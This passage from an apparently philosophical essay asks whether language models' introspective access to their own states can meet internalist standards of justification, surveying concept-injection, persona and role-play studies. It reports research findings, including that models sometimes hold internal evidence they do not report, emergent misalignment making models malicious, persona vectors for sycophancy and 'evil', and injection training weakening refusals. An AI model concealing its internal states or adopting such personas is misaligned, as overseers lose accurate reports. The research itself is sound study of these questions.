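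Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", whatever Lederman and Mahowald had injected. If noticing an injection gave a model some idea of its content, you would expect near misses instead, such as "sea" for "ocean". "Apple" looks like a default answer, because Qwen gives it a probability of 97% when simply asked to name a word. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%, although Llama doesn't favour it when asked to name a word. Lederman and Mahowald don't explain this.

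They also changed naming without changing detection much. In one experiment, they replaced the model's earlier reply of "Ok" with the name of the concept. Qwen's rate of correct naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8% at one layer, while its detection rate rose by at most 11.4 percentage points at any layer. In another, they stopped the injection before the model began to answer. Detection hardly changed, but the model gave the right word much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. The timing of Qwen's guesses is also consistent with this. Its wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer and its correct ones after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer.

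Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual but not what it is. If the injection continues while the model answers, it sometimes makes the model produce the right word, so on their account naming the concept is not introspection. They compare this account to a theory of human introspection by Nisbett and Wilson, whose 1977 review found that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour. An access internalist should find this kind of detection disappointing, because a person who feels that something has influenced her, but can't say what, doesn't thereby have access to a reason.

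Even the evidence for detection is weaker than the lack of false alarms suggests. At many layers, an injected Qwen was about as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had, though it had no way of knowing about the other model. At a layer and strength where this happened less, it said in 29% of responses that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always answered "no" to the question about the cow. Injections therefore make the model more likely to accept strange claims when the question has this form. The detection rate is evidence of introspection only to the extent that it exceeds these rates, and Lederman and Mahowald find a clear excess only at some layers.

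An earlier version of their paper treated the gap between questions about the model itself and questions about another model as evidence of direct access. They have since lost confidence in this interpretation, because the question about another model came at the end of a much longer prompt. When they put the question about the model itself into a similarly long prompt, detection at early layers also fell. When they shortened the prompt about another model, the gap shrank but often didn't disappear.

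### How a network could detect an injection

If some detection is real, there should be machinery in the network that carries it out. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for it in Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. They used a separately trained tool that splits the output of the feed-forward networks into features, patterns that tend to respond to something recognisable. They propose that detection happens in three steps:

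1. When there is no injection, "gate" features in the later layers favour the answer "No".
2. An injection activates many "evidence carrier" features in the layers just after it. Each responds more strongly the further the activations move in one particular direction. Some are connected to the concept, such as geological terms for "granite", and others respond to things like interjections.
3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates. "No" loses its advantage, and the model can report an injection.

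To test this, Macar and colleagues reset the most important gate features to the values they have without an injection. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. They also tried beginning the model's answer with a statement that it detected a thought, so that it only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates then reduced success only from 57.7% to 46.2%, which supports Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detecting and naming depend on largely different mechanisms. Copying the gates' values from an injected run into an ordinary one made the model report an injection in up to 25.1% of trials, so the gates are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

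The experiments also count against the idea that some injections simply make the model more likely to say "yes". If an injection in one direction had this effect, an equal injection in the opposite direction should have made "yes" less likely. But when Macar and colleagues injected the difference between pairs of easily detected concepts in each direction, both directions triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. Similarly, the gates are most active when there is no injection and become less active as the activations move far enough in either direction.

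The ability to detect injections comes from later stages of training. Before its training as an assistant, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B could tell injected trials from ordinary ones only after training on pairs of better and worse answers. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in activation space that leads Gemma to refuse requests, detection of weaker injections rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts as they learn to refuse requests.

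Other results suggest that models sometimes have evidence of an injection that they don't report. When Lederman and Mahowald's models denied detecting anything, their middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than they did without an injection. Macar and colleagues also describe *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), in which giving a Qwen model accurate information about how introspection might work in language models raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%. This matters to internalists who require only that a believer *can* become aware of a justifier, because a low detection rate under one prompt may be weak evidence of what the model could detect under another.

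Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed up this work with a harder task in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They showed a model ten labelled tokens, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked which token was affected. Because the text never changed and they scored only the first token of the answer, the model couldn't get the answer from the prompt or from its own output. Three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters found the right position in 44 to 66% of injected trials, averaged over six ways of labelling the tokens, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten. The models failed to locate random patterns of the same size, so they weren't just responding to the size of the change.

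These rates are probably higher than the models would achieve with an arbitrary concept, because Zou and colleagues selected the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary trials. The models also gave false alarms. With one set of labels, Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" in only 13% of trials without an injection.

Zou and colleagues traced the answers to attention heads, the units within each layer that collect information from earlier tokens. In the middle layers, 32 "gate heads" affect whether the model reports an injection, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer affect which position it reports. When the researchers copied the gate heads' output from an injection at one position and the router heads' output from an injection at another, the model named the position from the router heads' injection in about 38 to 40% of trials and the position from the gate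 heads' injection in 3 to 5%. Resetting the gate heads to their normal output suppressed reports even when the router heads carried information about the position.

Reporting where a disturbance is gives better evidence of access than a bare "yes", because the model has to give a different answer for each position. But it doesn't show that the model can report what the disturbance is.

### Is detecting an anomaly enough?

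Singh and colleagues argue that even a reliable detector might not introspect. They require both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation *about* the model's own processing. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever a certain number exceeds a threshold. It could be very accurate, and no outsider who saw only the input could match it, but it wouldn't represent its activations as its own states. Similarly, a model that classifies a film review as positive uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but nobody thinks this makes the classification introspective.

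Singh and colleagues also question what models detect in Lindsey's test. In that test, the activations are unusual in exactly those trials in which a researcher has altered them, so a model could succeed by detecting the unusual activations without detecting that someone had altered them. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but the researchers left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both did well on a version of Lindsey's original test, but they also frequently reported injected thoughts in the gaslight trials. When given a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of manipulation apart. Llama mostly said that its activations had been altered, and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

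In the two-option version, the model isn't entirely wrong to report an injected thought in a gaslight trial. A prompt about being obsessed with bread presumably does put the concept of bread into the model's activations, and the model had no way to say that the thought came from the text. The three-option results are harder to excuse, but they still don't show that the model fails to represent its own states. As Singh and colleagues note, a system could represent what it is thinking without knowing where the thought came from. People do this when they can't remember whether an idea was their own or something they read.

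Lindsey has evidence that some Claude models can distinguish injected concepts from text in at least one way. When he injected the concept of an unrelated word while Opus 4.1 read a sentence, the model could often repeat the sentence exactly if he asked for it, and name the word if he asked what it was thinking about. But his questions made clear which kind of information to retrieve, so the model didn't have to work out where an oddity had come from, which is what Llama and Qwen failed to do.

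Zou and colleagues reject the contrast between detecting anomalies and introspecting. They hold that detecting a change inside oneself is introspective if the report depends on the change, doesn't pass through the model's own text, and doesn't simply turn the change into words. This is a reasonable use of Lindsey's functional definition, but Singh and colleagues require something stronger. Which view an internalist should follow depends on what access requires. If it requires awareness of a state as one's own, the program with the threshold lacks it, and current models may too. McAllister's causal notion of access requires no representation of one's own states, so the objection would matter less on his view.

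### Neurofeedback and hidden labels

In neurofeedback, people watch a live reading of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues adapted the idea to models in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025). They showed a model sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", each with one of two labels based on the model's own activations while it read the sentence. The model then succeeded at labeling new sentences, which seemed to show that it could monitor those activations.

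Singh and colleagues found that the input alone was enough for the task. Some of the labels came from a probe for ethical violations, so a model could do well by judging whether each action was wrong. When they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, the probe still picked out a direction in the activations, but the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Other labels came from the direction in which the activations varied most. Simple classifiers that used only the token embeddings, the vectors for each token before any layer processes them, predicted these labels as well as the model did.

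They found the same problem in a study that comes much closer to epistemology. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence against facts they had learned in training, such as evidence that the capital of France is Rome. They measured how strongly the model's layers favoured each answer and asked the model to predict which of three levels this strength fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time for the true answer and 54% for the false one. But classifiers given only the initial vectors for "France" and "Rome", without the evidence, scored 50% and 55%. The familiarity of the names may be enough to make the prediction. A model that could track the conflict between what it had learned and what it was reading would have a kind of access that internalists care about, but this experiment doesn't show that models can do this.

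### Training models to introspect

Low success rates might also reflect a lack of practice, since ordinary training gives a model no experience of concept injection. Macar and colleagues trained a single vector and added it to Gemma's activations at one layer in every trial. On 100 concepts not used to train it, the vector raised detection by 75 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept by 55 points, without any false alarms. They think the vector mostly brings out an ability the model already has by making its reports more assertive.

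In *Steering Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa changed the models' weights with a small amount of further training. Their best results on new concepts were 95.5% for detection and 71.2% for naming, again without false alarms, although the trained models also became less likely to refuse harmful requests. These results make it hard to argue that the design of language models rules out accurate reports about injections. Singh and colleagues caution that such training may give a model a mechanism for one specific task. An internalist need not worry much about this if the mechanism gives real access, since children also have to learn to describe their feelings. The more serious worry is that a model trained on injections may have learned nothing about its ordinary states.

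Some studies train models to make decisions in a particular way and then test whether they can describe it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues trained models to make risky choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Plunkett, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options using randomly generated weights for each attribute. A model might learn to give a flat's rent twice as much weight as its size. The models then reported these weights accurately without seeing their own choices, and training them to report some weights improved their accuracy further. This result is more encouraging than Freedman and Toni's, whose models often misidentified the attribute that had mattered most in their choices.

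However, Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may come from stored knowledge about the model's preferences rather than from monitoring the decision as it happens. You can know that you generally care most about rent without noticing what made you choose a particular flat. Stored self-knowledge might be enough for an internalist who accepts dispositional states as justifiers, but not for one who requires awareness of what is supporting a belief now.

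The rates for untrained models may not carry over to newer ones, since Lindsey ran his experiments before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best overall. Among the others, success at detecting injected thoughts didn't closely follow general ability, and variants with different final training gave quite different results. Gurnee and colleagues' more recent experiments on Claude suggest that the type of state also matters, since injections outside the J-space were much less likely to lead to a report.

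### From injected thoughts to reasons

Current models thus have some access to their own states, but it is partial and depends on the task, the prompt and how they were trained. This bears on justification only indirectly, because an injected concept such as bread is not a reason to believe that Austin is the capital of Texas, or anything else about the world. Similarly, a man who notices a ringing in his ears has access to one of his states, but that doesn't show whether he can say why he believes that Austin is the capital.

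The proposed mechanism is a further reason for caution, because the gates in Gemma respond when activations depart from what is normal in the context. The "Texas" representation in the Dallas example is expected in its context, so such a detector would probably miss it. The states that justify sensible beliefs are usually just as ordinary, so a model could be very good at detecting unusual activations and still have no access to the states behind its answers.

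Lindsey's test with the prefilled word is something of an exception. The injected pattern supports the model's claim that it meant to say "bread". The claim is false, but on Feldman and Conee's view a false belief can be justified, as Smith's belief that Jones owned a Ford was. An internalist could likewise count the model's claim as justified if the pattern is a mental state and consulting it counts as access. This would not support the model's explanation of why bread came to mind, because the model made that explanation up.

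A more direct test would change an internal state that an answer depends on and check whether the model's account of its reasons changes too. In the Dallas example, researchers could replace the model's representation of Texas with one of California and ask why it answered "Sacramento". The timing of the question would matter, because once the model has written "Sacramento", it can infer from that answer that California was involved, as could anyone who knows the state capitals.

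## Which states belong to the model and which only to its parts

A personal-level state, such as a belief, belongs to the whole believer, while a subpersonal-level state belongs to one of the believer's component mechanisms. When you look at a mug, for example, early stages of your visual system turn differences in light intensity into information about edges, but you see the mug without having any beliefs about light intensities. Similarly, even if a model could report every activation behind an answer, it might be describing its machinery rather than anything it believes. Internalists need this boundary between the two levels, but for a language model it is unclear where the boundary lies and what the whole believer is.

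### Dennett's explanations and Stich's states

The distinction comes from Daniel Dennett's *Content and Consciousness* (1969). As Drayson explains in *The personal/subpersonal distinction*, Dennett was distinguishing two kinds of explanation. If you pull your hand off a hot stove, we can explain this by saying that it hurt, which is a fact about you, or by describing what the parts of your nervous system did. Psychologists in the 1960s had begun to describe such parts in mental terms, for example as discriminating between inputs or evaluating information.

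Critics thought it was a mistake to apply mental terms to a person's parts. They argued that a thinking person's parts need not think, just as the atoms in water aren't wet. They also feared a regress, since intelligent parts would themselves need explaining. Dennett replied that some parts behave enough like a person for the same words to apply. The regress ends because each level of parts can be less intelligent than the one above, until nobody needs mental terms to describe the parts.

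In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) called a state subdoxastic if it helps to cause beliefs without being a belief. For example, someone who learns the labels "grammatical" and "ungrammatical" from a few examples can then classify new sentences quite consistently, but she can't say how she does it. Her mind presumably stores information about the grammar of her language, and Stich finds it obvious that this information doesn't consist of beliefs.

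His second example is an experiment by Julesz, who showed each eye a copy of the same random pattern of dots. When he shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to float in front of or behind the rest. The visual system must register the mismatch between the two images, but the viewer knows only that some dots look closer.

Stich thinks beliefs have two marks that these states lack:

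- Access. If a normal, cooperative adult believes something, she will generally say so when asked, and she can become conscious of it. Nobody can recite the rules of their own grammar in this way.
- Inferential integration. Beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous", meaning that almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, given suitable further beliefs. A stored rule of grammar is much more isolated. If a linguist's theory conflicts with a rule your mind follows, you don't conclude that the theory is wrong.

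A third example is harder for Stich. Hess showed men two photos of a girl, identical except that he had enlarged her pupils in one. The men found her more attractive in that photo but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if Hess had asked about them, so the information was not entirely inaccessible to consciousness. Stich suggests that the question would have caused them to form a new belief. By contrast, asking for your mother's maiden name brings to mind something you already believed.

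### Why internalists need the line

If early visual states counted as mental in the mentalist's sense, two people with the same experiences, memories and beliefs could still differ in what they were justified in believing, merely because of a difference neither could ever notice in how their visual systems found edges.

Counting more states as mental also makes mentalism a weaker claim, because fewer pairs of believers are then exactly alike mentally. If every event in the brain counted as mental, any of them could be a justifier, and mentalists would disagree with externalists only about what happens outside the head. Access internalists have less need to separate mental states from other states, since they can reject a hidden state because reflection can't reveal it, but they still have to say whose reflection counts.

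Philosophers dispute the line between personal and subpersonal states. *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) points out that they typically give a few standard examples of the distinction and no definition. Drayson adds that Stich's distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states is not the same as Dennett's personal/subpersonal distinction. Stich assumed that beliefs correspond to states of a subsystem, so both beliefs and subdoxastic states appear in theories about a person's parts. "Subpersonal state" can therefore mean any state that such a theory mentions, including beliefs, or only the states that are not also beliefs. This ambiguity matters for language models because every activation is a state of some part of the network, but that alone doesn't show that an activation isn't also a belief.

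Some philosophers associated with the University of Pittsburgh, such as John McDowell, say that personal-level explanations give a person's reasons, while subpersonal ones give only causes. This would suit an internalist, since justifiers are supposed to be reasons. However, Drayson notes that Dennett's own example of a personal-level explanation involved pain, and that Dennett regarded explanations in terms of a person's parts as psychological too.

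Inferential integration is also contested as a mark of belief. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* argues that we tend to overestimate the sophistication of the states people put into words and underestimate that of nonverbal states. If both kinds are imperfectly integrated, integration can't single out the verbal ones as beliefs.

*Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, a Brains Blog piece with the same title as Stich's paper, describes cases where a state has only one of the two marks. Suppose you are disposed to judge that a certain principle of syntax is true, and you believe that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but you are not disposed to conclude that he is mistaken. It would be natural to criticise you for this, which suggests that the principle gives you a reason even though you don't reason from it. In the reverse case, you conclude that Chomsky is mistaken but have no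 idea why. An access internalist will probably say that you then resemble Norman the clairvoyant and need a reason you can find.

Hidden processing might also affect justification without containing any justifiers. Reliabilists accept this, since they think justification depends on how reliable the processing is. Susanna Siegel reaches a related conclusion for different reasons. In her example, Jill believes without good reason that Jack is angry with her, and this belief makes him look angry when she sees him. Siegel holds that Jill's experience gives her less support for believing he is angry than it normally would, even if she can't tell what shaped it. A mentalist can accept this verdict, since Jill's earlier belief is one of her mental states. An access internalist will find it harder to accept, because the belief's influence on what Jill sees is hidden from her.

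### Three states in a network

Stich was writing about people, so applying his marks to a network goes beyond what he claimed. His access mark also includes conscious awareness, which experiments on models don't test, so the ability to report has to serve as a proxy.

The first state to test is a feature that tracks parts of speech. Researchers have used probes to decode grammatical case, number and tense from activations, as Goldstein and Levinstein mention, but a state doesn't satisfy either mark just because it can be decoded. In Gurnee and colleagues' experiment, the word "adjective" entered the J-space only when they asked the model about the part of speech. As with the photos of the enlarged pupils, the question may have produced a new state. The original feature helped to select a word of the right kind, but there is no evidence that it could have contributed to other conclusions.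 On this evidence, it satisfies neither mark and looks subdoxastic.

Its isolation is hard to confirm, though. A researcher could tell the model to write the next word in capitals if it is an adjective, and check whether it does. But because this instruction mentions adjectives, it might create a new representation that the model then reasons from.

The "Texas" representation is an intermediate step in a two-step inference, and the marks give different results for it at different tokens. At the "Dallas" token, it seems to be reportable, as far as a lens can show, and it is used in at least one inference, since replacing it changes the capital the model names. At the final token, it is just as readable and can affect what the model says, but it plays almost no part in working out the capital, much like the principle of syntax that you accept but don't reason from.

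One inference is also far less than Stich requires. Gurnee and colleagues' swap of "France" for "China" comes closer to his standard because it changed the model's answers to several different questions.

Stored facts easily pass the test of access if the model gives them when asked. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin 2026) gives the example of a network that completes "Michael Jordan plays" with "basketball" by retrieving the fact from its weights. On Stich's account, this fact can pass the test even though the network doesn't use it when nobody is asking about Jordan, just as you have access to your mother's maiden name when you aren't thinking about it.

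But a right answer to a direct question reveals little about integration. A child who has memorised that Canberra is the capital of Australia may not know where the Australian parliament meets. The fact about Jordan would count as integrated if the model could also use it to judge whether he could teach someone to dribble or would suit a programme about basketball. The marks may therefore give the same result for facts the model can use widely and different results for facts it can only recite.

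### Weights, conversation or character

To apply Stich's marks, we also need to know whose reports and whose inferences to examine. Goldstein and Levinstein tend to think that questions about representation primarily concern the language model, while questions about dispositions to act primarily concern the chatbot built on it. Belief involves both representation and dispositions to act, so it may not be obvious whether the model or the chatbot has the belief.

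According to Beckmann and Butlin, David Chalmers rejects the view that the believer is the model itself, as defined by its architecture and weights. His reasons are that a model in this sense is an abstract function, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it.

Another answer is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whichever machines do the computing. Jonathan Birch objects that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation to the next, which he considers too little for a lasting mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that he overlooks the information that attention carries forward. In Llama 3 70B, the computation at the 101st token can draw on 64,000 connections to earlier positions (8 attention heads × 80 layers × 100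 earlier tokens), each carrying 128 numbers.

Beckmann and Butlin also give an example of what these connections can carry. Asked to continue the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyme, a version of Claude wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A representation of "rabbit" was already active before the second line began. A different model taking over after "His hunger" would receive the words but not that representation, and might end the line with "habit". They conclude that switching models mid-conversation probably replaces one mind with another, if there are minds there at all.

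The third answer is the character that speaks. Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" for a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits, which a model can return to in different contexts. Later stages of training favour the persona of a helpful assistant. Researchers have found persona vectors, which are directions in activation space that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or "evil". Moving the activations along one of them changes the model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. This helps explain emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task such as writing insecure code makes a model malicious in general.

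A conversation can also move a model from one persona to another. Beckmann and Butlin took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted from the assistant towards a character that claimed to be conscious. They edited the activations stored from the model's own earlier turns and left the text unchanged. When asked who it was, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten attempts without the edit and a "language model" in all ten with it. The test was small, but it suggests that the model recovers its persona partly from its earlier activations and not just from the words.

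Beckmann and Butlin develop the third answer in two ways. A mind could last for as long as one persona is active in one conversation, or it could be the machinery that produces that persona in every conversation. They take both seriously alongside the virtual instance and don't choose between them. The second depends on personas having natural boundaries, and they say the evidence for this is partial.

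### What a model accepts while it plays a part

A character's beliefs may differ from those of whoever plays it. In an example from *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen in a game of Dungeons and Dragons. The Queen says things were much better before they let bards into court. Roberta need not believe this. She has beliefs about how the Queen would behave, and she wants to keep the game going.

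In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) investigated whether models playing historical characters are in Roberta's position. They wrote false claims that each character would have believed, such as the claim, for Darwin, that a luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They then trained a probe to separate true statements from false ones, with false statements scoring 0 on average and true ones scoring 1.

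The researchers also had the model assert each claim and then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. This second test is close to a test of inferential integration, though they don't mention Stich. The results below are for Llama 3.3 70B.

| Training | Shift of the probe's score towards "true" | Stands by the claim | Reasons from the claim |
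|---|---|---|---|
| 300 question-and-answer pairs written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training, which includes self-descriptions written in character | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the misaligned model faced different falsehoods and its probe figure covers only those that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. Still, ordinary role-play seems to change little inside the model. After the lightest training, claims the character would have believed scored 0.43 on average, while truths the character would also have accepted scored 0.86. Instructing the model to be someone produced fluent imitations with similarly little internal change. Deeper character training changed the model more and made it more likely to deny modern truths.

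Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may measure how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. But its scores were somewhat related to the model's behaviour. With the lightly trained characters, the model defended about 7% of claims that scored one standard deviation below average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found larger changes without any training. They looked for a direction in Gemma 3 27B's activations that separated right from wrong answers to yes-or-no questions. To avoid finding a direction that only tracked which answer the model was supposed to give, they included prompts that declared it "opposite day". They then replayed conversations to the model and calculated

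margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, right answer) − *φ*(*q*, wrong answer)],

where *φ* is an answer's score along the direction and the sum runs over the questions *q*. A negative margin means that the wrong answers scored as more factual overall.

After a conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness, the margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions such as "Do you experience qualia?" (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, and the researchers count "no" as the right answer.) In a scripted argument between two chatbots about whether they were conscious, the scores flipped back and forth as the model took each side. Clearly fictional stories had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to its role rather than changing its beliefs. They read the activations after supplying an answer, and didn't establish that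 these activations cause anything the model says.

How a prompt assigns a role may also affect what the model itself believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a rival model, they had great difficulty getting it to admit that it was Gemini. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have this effect. When its instructions described an implausible scenario, such as guarding secret documents under the White House, it almost always gave its real identity once they told it to stop role-playing. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed what it believed about itself. If so, a character's belief can sometimes also be the model's.

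### One activation, three possible believers

When Gemma is generating lines for the side of the scripted argument that holds that chatbots are conscious, an activation represents "yes" as the factual answer to the question about qualia. Whether this is the believer's own state depends on what the believer is. None of the studies of role-play discusses internalism, so the consequences for it have to be inferred.

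If the believer is the model as defined by its weights, the activation is a passing state of its machinery, and so is everything else that happens in a conversation. Mentalism would then have the odd result that showing the model a forecast of rain gives it no new justification, because its weights stay the same. That would be like saying that Bob gained no justification when he left the air-conditioned lobby and felt the heat. Access internalism would have a worse problem, because weights that nobody is running can't become aware of anything.

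If the believer is the whole conversation, the activation probably belongs only to a part, because it helps the model keep track of what the present speaker would say and reverses when the other speaker takes over. The representation that the aether doesn't exist could be the believer's own even while the model is speaking as Darwin. For a mentalist, it would then count against what Darwin says. For an access internalist, it would count if the model could acknowledge it after the user ended the game. On this view of the believer, mentalism would also make two conversations with the same weights and text equally justified, even if they ran on different machines.

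If the believer is the character, the same activation could be that character's own belief that it is conscious, and the opposing character's view is not part of its evidence. The Darwin character would really be ignorant of modern physics, and his belief in the aether could be justified by what he knew, as the Newtonian physicist's beliefs were. A mentalist could then find two believers with different evidence in the same network, one after the other.

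An access internalist would ask what Darwin himself could find by reflecting. On that question, the experiments count against treating lightly trained characters as separate believers. Sturgeon and colleagues report that the model often withdrew a false claim while still speaking in character, so knowledge that should have belonged only to the player affected what the character said. The case for a separate believer is better with deeper character training, because the model kept to most of the character's claims and reasoned from them.

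Treating a persona as one believer across all its conversations creates a further problem. Beckmann and Butlin imagine two users who credibly tell the same persona incompatible things about a recent event. They think this may be tolerable, and compare it to a person holding different beliefs at different times. A mentalist could accept that the persona has both pieces of evidence, but an access internalist could not easily accept this, because the persona cannot find out in either conversation what the other user told it.

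## Whether text in the context window is accessible evidence

Within a conversation, a persona can easily look up what its user has told it, because the words are still in the context window. This text is more clearly accessible to the model than anything else that might justify its answers. Internalists still have to decide whether the text counts as inside the believer.

### How attention reads earlier text

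In each layer, attention computes three further vectors from every token's vector: a query, a key and a value. When the model processes the newest token, it compares that token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far, and a better match gives a token more weight. The result for token *t* is a weighted sum, which *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) gives as

*o*(*t*) = Σ *α*(*t*, *j*) *v*(*j*), for *j* from 1 to *t*,

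where *v*(*j*) is the value of token *j* and *α*(*t*, *j*) is its weight. Suppose a document contains the sentence "The perimeter is 30 cm", and the model is about to complete "The answer is". If the query matches the key at "30", information from that position enters the model's current vector.

By the middle layers, the vector at "30" has taken in information from earlier words, so its value can carry the information that 30 is a perimeter as well as the number itself. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) explains that the program stores the keys and values of past tokens in a KV cache and processes only the new token at each step. The model therefore draws on internal states it computed earlier as well as on the words.

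How much those stored states add is debatable. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues point out in *State over Tokens* (2025) that if the program deleted the cache, the model would recompute exactly the same vectors from the text. They compare the model to someone whose memory resets every ten seconds while she solves a problem on a whiteboard, and who can add only one word each time. She loses any result she doesn't write down. Conversely, according to *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), the stored keys and values are all the model needs from the past to compute its next output.

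Both claims assume a single model that nobody interferes with. The same words produce different vectors in a different model, so Beckmann and Butlin's "rabbit" representation would be lost if another model took over mid-rhyme. Lindsey's test with the prefilled word showed that changing the vectors can change a model's account of the same text.

### Otto's notebook

Andy Clark and David Chalmers raised a similar question about people in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their main example, which Smithies discusses, Inga remembers that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that whatever plays the same role as a belief is a belief, and that the notebook plays the role for Otto that memory plays for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the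 museum was on 53rd Street even before he opened the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers set four conditions for counting the information in Otto's notebook as something he believes. Otto must rarely act without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, he must be able to get the information easily, he must automatically endorse it, and it must be there because he consciously endorsed it in the past. Smithies notes that the last condition is controversial, since people can believe things they have never consciously endorsed.

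Clark and Chalmers weren't discussing language models, but text in the context window meets their first two conditions at least as well as a notebook does, because the network processes all of it before producing a token. The third condition is harder to meet. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), Claude's written reasoning about one set of source texts dismissed the source as misinformation 65% of the time, and Claude then departed from the source. A model's own reasoning is a better candidate than a user's document, but someone else may have supplied even those words. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "harness", the code around a model that builds its prompts and processes its answers, so a sentence can be in the window without the model ever having endorsed it.

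A mentalist can treat the text as part of the model's mind. Smithies thinks mentalism is clearly compatible with extended minds, since if Otto's notebook partly constitutes his beliefs, those beliefs are mental states like any others. Alternatively, a mentalist can say that only the states produced by reading the text can justify beliefs, just as Bob gained justification from feeling the heat and not from the heat itself.

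Suppose two models receive the same document in Basque, and only one of them has learned Basque. Only that model gains a reason to believe what the document says. A defender of the extended mind can reply that text a model can't read doesn't play the role of a belief. But then the difference between the models depends on reading the text, which favours the second option, at least for documents. The mentalist can easily accept this option, because the model stores vectors for every token in the window, but it works only if some of those vectors are mental states of the whole believer.

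The second option also avoids a problem that Bartholain raises for internalists who think that surroundings help determine mental states. On their view, two people who are alike on the inside could be in different mental states and have justification for different beliefs. For example, a man could have a brain exactly like Otto's but an unopened notebook that gives the address as 51st Street. If the notebooks are part of their minds, the two men already have different beliefs about the museum. This problem rarely arises for text in a language model's context window, because different text produces different vectors. A file that a model could open with a tool but hasn't is more like Otto's notebook.

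### Is reading a kind of reflection?

An access internalist can count text in the context window as available on demand, at least on a permissive notion of access, but counting the text as available by reflection is harder. Clark and Chalmers claim that when Otto consults his notebook, information flows within a single system that includes both, much as it flows within a brain. Gertler objects that introspection reveals only one's own states, whereas a friend could find out what Otto believes by reading the same notebook. Smithies thinks this objection is too quick, because the friend would also need to assume that Otto relies on the notebook.

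Smithies has a different argument. Suppose a visual illusion makes Otto read "51st" instead of "53rd". If the notebook contains his belief, he believes that the museum is on 53rd Street and also believes that he doesn't believe it. That combination is irrational, but nobody is irrational merely for misreading a page. According to Smithies, Inga does make a rational error when she fails to retrieve a belief from memory and concludes that she doesn't have it. He concludes that Inga has introspective access to her memory, while Otto has only perceptual access to his notebook. He thinks beliefs must be accessible by introspection to justify other beliefs, so he denies that the notebook contains any of Otto's beliefs.

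These arguments may give different results for a language model. By Gertler's standard, consulting the context window is not introspection, since the user can read the same words. Smithies's standard is harder to apply. The program gives the model the exact tokens, so no trick of the light can mislead it, and if the model copies "53rd" as "51st", the mistake lies in its own processing, as Inga's does. But Otto's illusion could also arise in his own visual system, so the comparison helps only if a network has a boundary between reading a sentence and thinking about it.

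A document can give a model evidence even if reading isn't reflection, just as hearing about the geese gave you a reason to believe they had landed. For an access internalist who requires justifiers to be accessible by reflection alone, the justifier would be the model's state of having read the document, and the model would need introspective access to that state. For access externalists such as Gibbons, it can be enough that Otto could learn the address by opening the notebook.

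### Three ways to the same answer

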